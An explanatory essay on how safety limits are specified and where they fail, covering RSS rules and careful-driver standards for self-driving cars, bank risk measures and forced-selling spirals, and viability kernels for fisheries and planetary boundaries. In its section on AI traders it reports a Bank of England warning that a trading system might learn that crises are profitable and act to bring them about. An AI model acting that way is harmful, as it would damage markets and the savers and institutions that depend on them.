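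Whether such a cut-in is reckless under RSS depends on the parameters, including the self-driving car's response time, which the other driver has no way of knowing. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 45 km/h and a driver enters its lane 7.6 m ahead at 52 km/h. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s² and the self-driving car has a response time of 1 second, the minimum distance is 13.6 m, so the driver has cut in recklessly and would be to blame for a crash. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, the minimum is only 1.5 m, and the self-driving car would be to blame.

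Experiments also suggest that people adjust to automated cars in different ways. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field test in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated car, and another in which drivers behaved differently only if they could see that the car was automated. In a driving simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues found that drivers responded differently to automated cars that yielded, refused to yield or adapted to them. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports that some participants sped up to merge ahead of automated cars, while others kept a greater distance.

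Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, modelled what would happen if human drivers took full advantage of cautious automated cars. The model treats each cut-in as a game in which the human driver knows that an automated car will always yield. The driver accepts a gap of 12 m in front of an automated car but demands 23 m in front of another human. When half the cars were automated, capacity on a simulated stretch of road where cars change lanes fell by about 7%, from 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles an hour. Capacity was lowest at about 45% automation and exceeded the all-human level only above 85%.

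The size of this effect is uncertain. Song assumes that each aggressive cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds. The loss is about 1% if the disturbance lasts 5 seconds and about 9% if it lasts 25. Drivers in the model also halve the gap they accept, whereas drivers in the Waymo data reduced it by only a fifth. Song suggests that automated cars could leave smaller gaps where cut-ins are common, but a car that follows RSS cannot leave a gap smaller than the RSS minimum distance.

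*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) points out that simulations of mixed traffic usually represent human drivers with fixed parameters, so the simulated drivers cannot adapt. It also cites evidence that drivers follow the vehicle ahead more closely after driving beside automated vehicles that keep short gaps. Automated cars might therefore make other drivers bolder or more careful, and limits taken from older recordings may become outdated.

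Hasuo calls RSS rules "irrevocable" because they are mathematically proved, and expects people to use them for decades. This holds for the theorem, but the numbers in it may have to change if drivers start to behave differently, as people do when a safety device encourages them to take more risks. Someone therefore has to keep checking how drivers behave.

### What a safety record can show

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a formula partly because they distrusted statistical testing. They put the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for a risk of one in a billion per hour would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and developers would have to repeat the testing whenever they changed the software. Simulation would not solve the problem,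 because a new version might confuse human drivers in ways the simulator did not represent.

Statistics have proved more useful than this suggests. Waymo's own analysis found that its driverless cars were in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Establishing a fatality risk of one in a billion per hour would still take about 30 billion miles, but comparing injury crash rates takes far fewer because injury crashes are much more common than deaths. The result also reflects how other drivers actually behave around the cars, including any who cut in.

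However, an average can hide dangerous behaviour in rare situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so the incident did not add to the count of injury crashes.

The RSS theorem would not have ruled out the incident either. It concerns collisions, and a car can drive into a closed road while keeping a safe distance from everything around it. "Never enter a closed road" is a valid safety property, but a car can obey it only if it recognizes cones, signs and police cars as a closure.

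### Official rules

Regulators have mostly compared automated vehicles with a good human driver instead of adopting RSS. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, describes how a careful and competent driver would respond to a hazard. The automated system should avoid any crash that such a driver would have avoided.

Applying this standard still takes a formula to calculate what the careful driver would have done. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, compared three such formulas. They trained simulated vehicles to cause crashes with an automated car, then checked whether a reference driver in the car's position would have avoided them. The reference driver in the UN regulation would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes, one from a Japanese model 79.7% and one following RSS 97.1%.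 All three would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes and none would have avoided 2.2%, so whether the remaining 24% counted as avoidable depended on the model. Ordinary crashes might produce less disagreement, since the researchers deliberately generated difficult cases.

A human benchmark can also be too lenient. In the 103 m example, a computer that responds in 0.3 seconds instead of 1 second needs only about 70 m. It could therefore prevent some crashes that a careful human could not, but a rule based on human ability would not require it to.

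Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. An investigator can apply the comparison with a careful driver to a single crash, but only statistics can show the effect on the roads as a whole. Those statistics have to include the crashes of human drivers who change their habits because of the automated vehicles.

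## Banks, where risk limits change what they measure

A bank that sells assets to get back within its risk limit pushes down their price, which weakens every other bank that owns them. Cars differ in this respect, because braking to restore a safe distance doesn't weaken the brakes of the cars nearby. Regulators write many of these risk limits as probabilities, and mathematicians have tried to use axioms to determine which limits make sense.

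### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the risk measure that financial institutions use most. The VaR of a portfolio at the 95% level is the smallest amount x such that the loss L is no more than x with a probability of at least 95%:

VaR₉₅ = min{x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ 0.95}

A limit on VaR is therefore a safety specification. If a bank's daily VaR at this level must not exceed 10 million, its probability of losing more than 10 million tomorrow must be at most 5%.

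The VaR of a combined position can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose two independent bonds each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing. The VaR of each bond is 0, because it loses nothing with probability 96%. The chance that at least one bond loses 100 is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is 100.

Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is a better measure here. For one bond, the worst 5% consists of the 4% in which it defaults and 1% in which it does not, so the average loss is 80. For the pair, it consists of the 0.16% in which both default and 4.84% in which only one does, so the average loss is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100)/5, or about 103, which is less than the 160 obtained by adding the two bonds' separate values.

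| | One bond | Sum for two bonds measured separately | The pair measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 95% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall at 95% | 80 | 160 | about 103 |

A VaR limit can also encourage the risks it is meant to restrain, because VaR depends on how likely a large loss is but not on its size. A limit of 50 prevents a trader from holding one of each bond but allows a thousand of the first, which together have a 4% chance of losing 100,000.

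### Axioms for a measure of risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, asked which properties any sensible measure should have. Let X be the value of a position at the end of a period, negative if it has made a loss, and let ρ(X) be the cash that its owner must add to make it acceptable. They called ρ coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** If X is worth at least as much as Y whatever happens, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
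- **Translation invariance.** Adding an amount m of cash lowers the requirement by m, so ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m. (This version ignores interest.)
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling a position doubles its risk, and in general ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ > 0.
- **Subadditivity.** Combining positions creates no extra risk, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

VaR fails the fourth axiom, as the bonds show, while expected shortfall satisfies all four.

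The same idea can be stated as a set A of acceptable positions, just as a property of a program is a set of acceptable traces. The set contains every position that cannot lose money and none that is certain to lose it. Any mixture of two acceptable positions is acceptable, and so is any multiple of one. The risk of X is then the least cash that brings it into the set:

ρ(X) = inf{m : X + m ∈ A}

Using a coherent risk measure amounts to choosing a set of probability models and reporting the largest expected loss among them. For expected shortfall at 95%, the set contains every model that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the original model does. The worst of these models raises the chance that one bond defaults from 4% to 80%, which gives an expected loss of 80.

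### Objections to the axioms

The axioms replaced an informal notion of safety with an exact one, but critics dispute whether it is the right notion. He, Kou and Peng (2021), in *Risk Measures*, argue that a merger can create risk. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 because of losses at its Singapore unit, and they point out that the rest of the bank would have survived if the unit had been a separate company. They add that a subadditive measure gives banks a reason to merge until they are too big to fail. The Barings example is only partly convincing, because separating the unit would have protected the rest of the bank without reducing the loss, which the unit's creditors would have borne instead.

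He and colleagues also think VaR's failures are rarer than textbook examples suggest. With the two bonds, VaR violates subadditivity only at levels between about 92% and 96%. At 99%, the pair has a VaR of 100, the same as each bond alone. For most kinds of continuous risk, VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail, unless extreme losses are so common that the expected loss is infinite. But raising the level doesn't remove the problem for bonds. If each bond defaults with probability 0.8%, VaR violates subadditivity at 99%, and a bank can choose its bonds to suit the level.

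Positive homogeneity is harder to defend. Selling ten times as many shares can cost more than ten times as much, because buyers run out. In *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, Föllmer and Schied therefore replaced positive homogeneity and subadditivity with the weaker requirement of convexity. Under convexity, a mixture of two positions cannot be riskier than the weighted average of their risks, but risk can grow faster than size.

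Homogeneity also lets some dangerous positions grow without limit. Consider a bet that gains 5 with probability 99.9% and loses 100 otherwise. The worst 2.5% of cases contain the 0.1% in which it loses and 2.4% in which it wins, so its expected shortfall at 97.5% is (0.1 × 100 − 2.4 × 5)/2.5, or −0.8. Because this is negative, the bet is acceptable without any added capital. By homogeneity, a bet a million times as large is acceptable too, although it has a 0.1% chance of losing 100 million. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) reports more generally that a regulator who uses a positively homogeneous measure cannot rule out such opportunities in advance unless the measure is as strict as assuming the worst possible outcome.

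Another complaint about expected shortfall is that a larger gain in good times can make a bet acceptable, even though depositors face exactly the same loss. If the same bet gained 4 instead of 5, its expected shortfall would be 0.16 and the bank would have to add cash. VaR avoids this problem only because it takes no account of the loss at all.

Every measure of rare losses is hard to estimate. Evidence cited by He and colleagues suggests that even 5,000 daily observations, about 20 years of trading, may not show whether extreme losses become rare quickly or slowly. Expected shortfall is an average, so a few extreme observations can change it greatly. They prefer the median of the worst cases to their mean. At the 95% level, this median shortfall equals VaR at 97.5%, so it is more stable than expected shortfall, but like VaR it can be higher for a combined portfolio than for the sum of its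 parts. For example, two bonds that each default with probability 2% can have a median shortfall of 0 separately and 100 together.

### When every bank sells at once

All these measures treat a bank's losses as if they came from outside. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, compare this to roulette, where bets do not affect the wheel. They think markets in a crisis are more like poker, because the outcome depends on what the other players do. They use the term "endogenous risk" for risk that market participants generate or amplify themselves.

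Forced selling is the main mechanism. Suppose that many identical banks each have assets of 100, debts of 90 and capital of 10. Each bank's VaR is 10% of its assets and may not exceed its capital, so every bank is exactly at its limit. Suppose also that when every bank sells assets worth 1, the price falls by 0.05%. An outside shock then lowers the price by 1%:

| Cause of the price fall | Price fall | Assets | Capital | Assets allowed | Each bank must sell |
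|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock | 1% | 99.0 | 9.00 | 90.0 | 9.0 |
| First sale | 0.45% | 89.6 | 8.60 | 86.0 | 3.6 |
| Second sale | 0.18% | 85.8 | 8.44 | 84.4 | 1.4 |
| Third sale | 0.07% | 84.3 | 8.38 | 83.8 | 0.5 |

The sales die out after the price has fallen by about 1.7%. If only one bank had been at its limit, it would have sold 9 and the price would hardly have moved. In a thinner market, where selling 1 lowers the price by 0.12%, the same shock lowers the price by about 5.9%, and the banks sell more than two fifths of their assets. Every bank returns to its limit after each round, so the safety rule works as written at each bank, just as the parts of the English reactor did.

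The table also leaves out the rise in measured risk as prices fall, which Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand note in *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*. If the banks' models now put VaR at 12% of assets, capital of 8.3 supports assets of only about 70, and each bank has to sell another 14.

In calm periods the process runs in reverse. If measured VaR falls to 5% of assets, capital of 10 supports assets of 200, so banks buy more and prices rise. The limit is loosest while banks are building up the positions they will later have to sell.

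Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, describe the result as a fixed point, a level of risk that traders produce when they expect it and act on it. As an illustration, suppose that outside events cause volatility of 4% and that traders' reactions add half of whatever volatility they expect. If they expect 20%, they get 14%. If they then expect 14%, they get 11%, and the figure eventually settles at 8%. If reactions add three quarters instead of half, it settles at 16% with the same outside events. A shared rule that makes traders react more strongly can therefore raise the risk it is meant to limit. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, in *Endogenous extreme events and the dual role of prices*, add that such reactions can produce frequent extreme price moves even when the outside shocks follow a bell curve. One of their examples is the "flash crash" of US shares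 in May 2010.

Danielsson and Shin use London's Millennium Bridge to explain why past data can mislead. Its engineers apparently assumed that pedestrians step independently, in which case thousands of people would almost never walk in step. When the bridge swayed on its opening day in 2000, everyone adjusted their stance at the same time, which made it sway more. In later tests, the movement grew slowly as the number of people rose to 156, then much faster when ten more were added. Data collected with 100 people on the bridge would therefore have given little warning.

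The best-documented financial case is the stock market crash of October 1987. Funds holding about $100 billion followed portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells shares when prices fall and buys when they rise. From 14 to 16 October the market fell by around 10%. The strategy called for sales of about $12 billion, but the funds managed only about $4 billion, so they still had much left to sell when the market opened on Monday 19 October. The strategy's mathematics was sound for a small trader, but it assumed that there would always be buyers, and this stopped being true when many funds used it. Formal programmes covered only about 3% of the market, so portfolio insurance was not the whole cause, though other investors were following similar rules informally.

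Regulators have sometimes relaxed a limit to prevent this kind of spiral. British life insurers had to show that they would remain solvent if shares fell by a further 25%. Regulators suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and weakened it when markets fell again in 2002. Suspending a rule in a crisis is reasonable if firms have built up reserves beforehand, but firms that expect a suspension have less reason to build them.

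### Banks that diversify in the same way

Banks can also fail together without selling anything. Nicholas Beale and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, modelled banks that spread their money over the same set of assets. In a small version with two banks and two assets, each asset independently loses 20% of its value with probability 9% and 40% with probability 1%. A bank fails if it loses more than 12% of its money.

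If each bank specialises in a different asset, it fails whenever its asset loses anything, which has a 10% probability. If both banks split their money equally between the two assets, each bank survives a 20% loss on a single asset, because it loses only 10% overall. Each bank fails if both assets lose 20% (probability 0.81%) or at least one loses 40% (1.99%).

| | A given bank fails | Both banks fail |
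|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 1% |
| Both banks hold half of each | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Diversifying makes each bank safer but almost triples the chance that both fail. Society is better off with specialised banks if a double failure costs more than ten times as much as a single one. Beale and colleagues similarly concluded that a regulator should want banks to diversify in different ways when the cost to society rises faster than the number of failures.

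A VaR limit can rule out the arrangement the regulator would prefer. A specialised bank has a VaR of 20% at the 95% level, above its capital of 12%, while a bank that holds half of each asset has a VaR of 10%. Requiring each bank's VaR to be below its capital therefore pushes both banks into the same portfolio.

### Measures for the whole system

After the 2007–09 financial crisis, researchers looked for risk measures for all banks together. In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier define a bank's CoVaR as the VaR of the whole financial system given that the bank is in a particular condition. Their main measure, ΔCoVaR, is the system's VaR when the bank's loss is at its own VaR minus the system's VaR when the bank is having a median week. For example, if the system's VaR is 10% in the first case and 4% in the second, ΔCoVaR is 6 percentage points.

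Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated ΔCoVaR from weekly share prices of US financial firms from 1971 to 2013. Larger firms, firms with more debt and firms that relied more on short-term funding tended to have a higher ΔCoVaR later. A forecast based on data up to the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of ΔCoVaR during the crisis. This is useful for identifying dangerous banks, but the forecast predicts ΔCoVaR, not the losses. Adrian and Brunnermeier also warn that ΔCoVaR does not show causation. A bank can score highly because its failure would harm others, or because it holds the same assets as other banks.

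SRISK, another measure, estimates how much capital a bank would lack if the market fell sharply. Suppose a bank has debts of 75 and shares worth 25, so its assets are 100. If it should have capital equal to 20% of its assets, it has 5 more than it needs. If its shares are expected to fall by 40% in a crisis, they would then be worth 15 and its assets 90. It would need capital of 18, so its SRISK is 3.

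*Back to the Future* (Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues, 2018) tested both measures on New York banks in eight panics between 1873 and 1933. American deposits had no federal insurance then, so withdrawals show which banks people distrusted. The measures helped identify, up to six months ahead, the banks that would lose the most deposits, even after controlling for ordinary measures of risk. Bank size did about as well in simple correlations, but the two measures still added information.

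The two measures were much worse at predicting when a panic would come. The evidence that they gave early warning was weak, and neither had significant predictive power while the economy was growing. This is a serious weakness for a safety limit, because banks build up risk during booms. However, the test is stricter than most, because the measures were designed for modern banks.

Brownlees and colleagues relied on share prices because banks keep changing how they fund themselves in response to regulation. Before the American Civil War, banks issued their own notes, and states regulated the collateral behind them. Stricter collateral rules made notes safe but less profitable, so banks turned to uninsured deposits, which led to new panics. Deposit insurance then made deposits safe, regulators turned to limiting bank debt, and banks moved into the wholesale and off-balance-sheet funding that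 failed in 2008. A specification based on notes or deposits would have missed the next crisis.

Other researchers have extended the axioms from single positions to whole systems. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013) combine all the firms' gains and losses into one figure and apply an ordinary risk measure to it. Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber (2015), in *Measures of Systemic Risk*, object that this usually gives the cost of a bail-out after the damage is done. Suppose a bank is short by 1 unit of money and its failure would cost society 20. Giving the bank 1 in advance would prevent the loss, while compensating society afterwards would take 20.

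Their own measure starts from a model that assigns a random outcome Yₖ for society to each allocation k of capital among the firms. Given a set A of acceptable outcomes, the systemic risk is the set of all additional allocations m that are sufficient:

R(Y; k) = {m : Yₖ₊ₘ ∈ A}

The answer is a set because several allocations may work. For instance, a system might be acceptable if one bank receives 10 or if two banks receive 4 each. A regulator can choose the cheapest. *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets* (2015) also allows the allocation to depend on the outcome, so that cash goes to the banks that turn out to need it.

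These definitions are exact, but using them requires a model of how distress spreads and a decision about which outcomes society will accept. Feinstein and colleagues also assume that more capital never makes the outcome worse. This is plausible if banks keep the same portfolios, but they may use new capital to expand. In the forced-selling example, banks with capital of 20 could hold assets of 200. The same 1% shock would then make each bank sell 18 instead of 9, and their first sales would lower the price by 0.9% instead of 0.45%.

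### Current rules and AI traders

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, based its 1996 rules for trading losses on VaR at the 99% level. Its newer standard, completed in 2019, uses expected shortfall at 97.5%. The two measures give almost the same number for losses that follow a bell curve, so the change matters mainly when extreme losses are more common than under a bell curve. Canada and Japan have adopted the newer standard, while the European Union has postponed it more than once.

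Supervisors still use VaR to check banks' models because it is easier to compare with actual losses. Under the 1996 rules, a supervisor counts how many of the past 250 trading days had losses above the 99% VaR, and up to four are acceptable. If days are independent, a correct model has about an 11% chance of exceeding four, and a model whose VaR is exceeded on 2% of days instead of 1% has a 44% chance of passing. One bank's history can therefore roughly test a daily probability, but not the probability of a crisis that occurs once in several decades.

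The rules for the whole system use simpler measures than CoVaR. The largest international banks must hold extra capital based on indicators such as their size and links with other banks. Regulators can also require a countercyclical buffer, which banks build up in good times and may use in bad ones. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut this buffer from 1% to zero. The cut had a similar purpose to suspending the insurers' test, but it followed a rule that banks knew in advance.

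None of these rules directly limits how similar banks' trading decisions may be, and officials have begun to ask whether AI will make those decisions more similar. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models or data might take similar positions and sell at the same time under stress. It also said that a trading system might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

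Some early experimental evidence is more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models as the traders. The models relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. But the experiments tested whether traders copy one another, which forced selling doesn't require. The banks in the table sell together because they follow the same rule and see the same price.

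## Fisheries and the climate, where safety means keeping recovery possible

A fish stock recovers only as fast as the fish breed, whereas a bank can sell assets within days to get back under its limit. So a fishery can meet every limit today and still be certain to break one later. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began developing in the 1970s, identifies the states from which people can stay within the limits forever.

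### The viability kernel of a fishery

A viability problem consists of a rule for how the state changes, the actions available at each step, and a safe set. The viability kernel contains every state from which some sequence of actions keeps the system in the safe set forever.

Suppose that a fish stock x can reach at most 100 and grows by x(1 − x/100) a year. If the fleet catches c, next year's stock is

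x + x(1 − x/100) − c

The stock must never fall below 10, and the catch must be at least 16 every year. *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* gives several reasons for requiring a minimum catch, such as covering fixed costs and preserving jobs. At the minimum catch, the stock changes as follows:

| Stock | Growth in a year | Change after a catch of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | −7 |
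| 15 | 12.75 | −3.25 |
| 20 | 16 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | +9 |
| 80 | 16 | 0 |

A stock of 15 meets the constraint today, but even the minimum catch reduces it to 11.75 after one year and to about 6 after two. Any larger catch makes it fall faster. At 20, growth exactly replaces the minimum catch, so the kernel begins at 20 even though the safe set begins at 10.

*Ecosystem Viable Yields* (De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues, 2011) describes a general way to find the kernel. The method starts with the whole safe set and removes every state from which no permitted action leads back into the set. It repeats this step on the smaller set that remains until no more states are removed. In the fishery, the lower edge of the set rises from 10 to 14.0, 16.3, 17.7 and 18.6, and approaches 20. Each edge is the smallest stock that can stay in the safe set for a given number of years, so a stock must be at least 16.3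 to stay there for two years.

"The stock is at least 10" fails as an invariant for the same reason as "not both green" at the traffic lights. The kernel is weaker than an invariant because it requires only that each state have at least one safe action, not that every action be safe. A manager with a stock of 25 can still ruin the fishery by allowing a catch of 24.

Managers have traditionally aimed for the maximum sustainable yield, the largest constant catch that a stock can support. In this example, that catch is 25, at a stock of 50. If one bad year leaves the stock at 49, growth is slightly less than 25, and a fleet that keeps catching 25 will eventually wipe out the fish. De Lara and colleagues prefer to guarantee a minimum catch and adjust the actual catch to the stock each year.

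### Barrier functions

The manager also needs a rule for setting the catch, which a barrier function h provides. The function is zero or positive inside the set where the manager wants to keep the stock, and negative outside it. In the fishery, h(x) = x − 20 measures how far the stock is above the edge of the kernel.

The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s that, under mild conditions, a system stays in such a set exactly when h is never decreasing at the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a version that applies throughout the set, so that the controller begins to act before the system reaches the edge:

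dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = h/2, the margin h may shrink by at most half its current size per year, so it can approach zero but never cross it. For the fishery, this means

c ≤ x(1 − x/100) + (x − 20)/2

Suppose the fleet wants to catch 25. At a stock of 40 the limit is 34, so the fleet can take all 25. At 26 the limit is about 22, and at 20 it is 16. The controller changes the fleet's plan only when the plan would break the condition, and then as little as possible.

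The function is a valid certificate because the catch limit is at least 16 for every stock from 20 to 100, so the fleet can always obey both rules. The function x − 10 would not work, because at a stock of 10 it would limit the catch to 9, which is below the minimum.

Ames and colleagues note that noise and modelling errors can still push a system out of the set, and that following the same condition then brings it back. In the fishery, this recovery fails below 20, where no permitted catch lets the stock recover. A cautious manager would therefore use x − 30. If the stock drops to 25, the catch limit is 16.25, and the stock rises to 27.5 the next year. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a slightly larger set. For example, if growth can fall short by up to 1 a year, this manager's stock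 never drops below 28.

A controller can check the barrier condition with little computation, because the check uses only the current state. Finding the kernel takes much more. A common method divides the state space into a grid. With 100 values for each variable, the grid has 100 cells for one species, 10,000 for two and a trillion for six. A barrier function avoids this search only if someone can find a suitable h by other means and prove that it works.

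### Anchovy and hake off Peru

De Lara and colleagues applied viability theory to Peru's extremely productive anchovy fishery and to the hake that eat anchovy. They fitted a five-parameter predator–prey model to yearly stocks and catches from 1971 to 1981. The safe set required at least 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 200,000 tonnes of hake.

At those minimum stocks, 7 million tonnes of anchovy would become about 12.4 million after a year of growth and losses to hake, so the fleet could take about 5.4 million tonnes and leave 7 million. The same calculation for hake gives a catch of 56,800 tonnes. De Lara and colleagues proved that, in the model, a manager starting from the 1971 stocks could guarantee at least these catches every year without letting either species fall below its minimum.

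The two guarantees depend on each other. If the minimum for hake were 300,000 tonnes, the hake would eat more anchovy, and the guaranteed anchovy catch would fall to about 4.5 million tonnes. De Lara and colleagues note that Peruvian managers often raised the minimum for anchovy before an El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, without considering lower catches of other species.

In reality, the fleet caught far more in 1971, and the stocks stayed well below the minimums for fourteen years. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009), an earlier analysis, required catches of only 2 million tonnes of anchovy and 5,000 of hake. Even so, only the first year's stocks were in the kernel, and every later year's were outside the safe set itself.

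This history shows that a viable fishery can collapse, but not that the calculated catches would have prevented the collapse. The model leaves out El Niño and other environmental changes, to which anchovy are very sensitive. De Lara and colleagues found it encouraging that Peru's quotas for 2006 and 2007 were fairly close to their figures, but this is weak support because they had fitted the model to data from about thirty years earlier. They warn against using the figures for present management.

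Their method also avoids the computationally intensive grid by using a formula for the kernel, which they could derive because each species has its own fishing effort. If the same nets catch both species, the formula no longer applies and the kernel is smaller.

### Planetary boundaries

Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed a safe set for the whole planet in 2009. They named nine processes that regulate the Earth, including climate change, freshwater change and ocean acidification, and set limits on how far people may alter each. The limits are meant to keep conditions like those of the Holocene, the past 11,700 years, in which people developed farming and cities. According to *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024), Switzerland included these limits in its sustainable development strategy and regularly compares its environmental footprint with them.

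The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research assesses the boundaries every year. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, summarises the September 2026 assessment:

| Zone | Processes |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows such as nitrogen and phosphorus, novel substances such as synthetic chemicals |
| Increasing risk | Land use, freshwater, ocean acidification |
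| Safe | Ozone layer, airborne particles (though some regions exceed safe levels) |

All seven breaches are the largest on record, according to Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Erde am Limit* (2026).

IEMA's *Six out of nine planetary boundaries breached scientists warn* explains that crossing a boundary raises the probability of irreversible damage, but disaster does not necessarily follow at once. The assessment therefore measures how far the Earth is outside the safe set, but not whether it can get back or by which route.

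### Shelters, glades and lakes

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, classify states by what people can still do. They distinguish the default course, which the system takes if nobody intervenes, from the courses that management can produce. The main regions are:

| Region | What can happen from there |
|---|---|
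| Shelter | The system stays acceptable for ever without management |
| Glade | Management can reach a shelter without leaving the acceptable states |
| Lake | Management can keep the system acceptable for ever, but can reach a shelter only by passing through unacceptable states |
| Backwater | Management can keep the system acceptable for ever, but can never reach a shelter |
| Eddy | The system can become acceptable again and again, but cannot stay so |
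| Abyss | The system will end in a trench whatever anyone does |
| Trench | The system is unacceptable and always will be |

Suppose the fleet in the earlier example catches 21 a year unless a manager intervenes. Growth is 21 at a stock of 30, so stocks above 30 are in a shelter. Stocks between 20 and 30 are in a glade. From 25, for example, the stock rises above 30 after two years at a catch of 16. A stock of 15 is outside the kernel but can still recover. Closing the fishery for a year would break the rule on minimum catches, but it would raise the stock to 27.75, which is back in the glade. A list of thresholds would put stocks of 15, 25 and 35 in the same category, since all are above 10.

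The classification also shows how limits interact, since the anchovy stock needed for viability depends on the amount of hake. Suppose Peru requires an anchovy catch of at least 5 million tonnes. In De Lara and colleagues' model, an anchovy stock of 7 million tonnes is then viable only if there are no more than about 247,000 tonnes of hake, while a stock of 9 million tonnes is viable with up to about 504,000 tonnes.

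Heitzig and colleagues found something similar in a simple model of how carbon moves between land, sea and air. From some states within every limit, the system is likely to cross the climate limit and then the limit for life on land before it returns to safety. No available management can keep it within the limits throughout if it starts from these states. They chose the parameters fairly arbitrarily, so the result illustrates a possibility and is not a forecast.

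Heitzig and colleagues regard the lake as a particularly nasty case. In their example, two types of plant compete for a field, and total cover must stay above 0.65 to provide enough harvest. Under normal harvesting, the less productive type settles at 0.52 and the more productive type at 0.79. The less productive type also settles at 0.79 if farmers harvest half as intensively. Farmers with the less productive type can either restrict their harvests for ever or switch to the more productive type and endure poor harvests during the change. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a rapid move to a carbon-free economy might pose the same choice if it temporarily made poorer countries worse off.

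Cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight might make temperatures acceptable, but if people kept emitting greenhouse gases and the cooling then stopped, the Earth would warm very quickly. A temperature threshold cannot distinguish this artificially cooled state from one that stays cool without intervention.

Nobody has established which region the Earth is in. Heitzig and colleagues assume for discussion that it is in an unacceptable state from which it can still reach a shelter. Their examples have only two freely changing variables. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) redefines the regions in terms of viability kernels so that a computer can find them, but a realistic model of the Earth has far too many variables for this to work on a fine grid.

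### Errors in the model

Every kernel depends on a model of how the system changes. If the fish grow 20% more slowly than the manager thinks, the stock must satisfy 0.8x(1 − x/100) ≥ 16, and the kernel begins at 27.6 instead of 20. A manager would believe a stock of 24 was safe, but even at the minimum catch it would fall below 10 in the fifth year. If growth is more than 36% lower, no stock size can support the required catch and the kernel is empty.

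Two standard kernels account for uncertain growth. A robust kernel contains the states from which some policy keeps the system safe for every growth rate in a given range. A stochastic kernel contains the states from which some policy keeps the system safe for a given period with at least a given probability. Suppose that growth each year is equally likely to be 20% above or 20% below the formula. From a stock of 24, the fishery fails within five years only if growth is below the formula in all five, which has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%.

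| Assumption about growth | Kernel begins at |
|---|---|
| Exactly as in the formula | 20 |
| Always 20% higher | 15.8 |
| Always 20% lower | 27.6 |
| Anywhere within 20%, and the fishery must survive the worst case for ever | 27.6 |
| 20% higher or lower at random, and the fishery must survive five years with 95% probability | 23.9 |

The robust kernel is safer, but if the formula was right, a manager who closes the fishery at 25 puts crews out of work unnecessarily. The stochastic kernel is less strict, but it needs probabilities as well as a range, and a longer period would raise its boundary.

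### Thresholds that nobody has seen

Some errors are easy to discover in time. A stock of 60 should grow by 24 a year, so if it grew by only 19, the manager could detect the error while the stock was still large. But suppose that below 25 the fish are too scattered to find mates. Data from a stock of 60 would not show this, and the manager might learn of it only after the stock had fallen too far.

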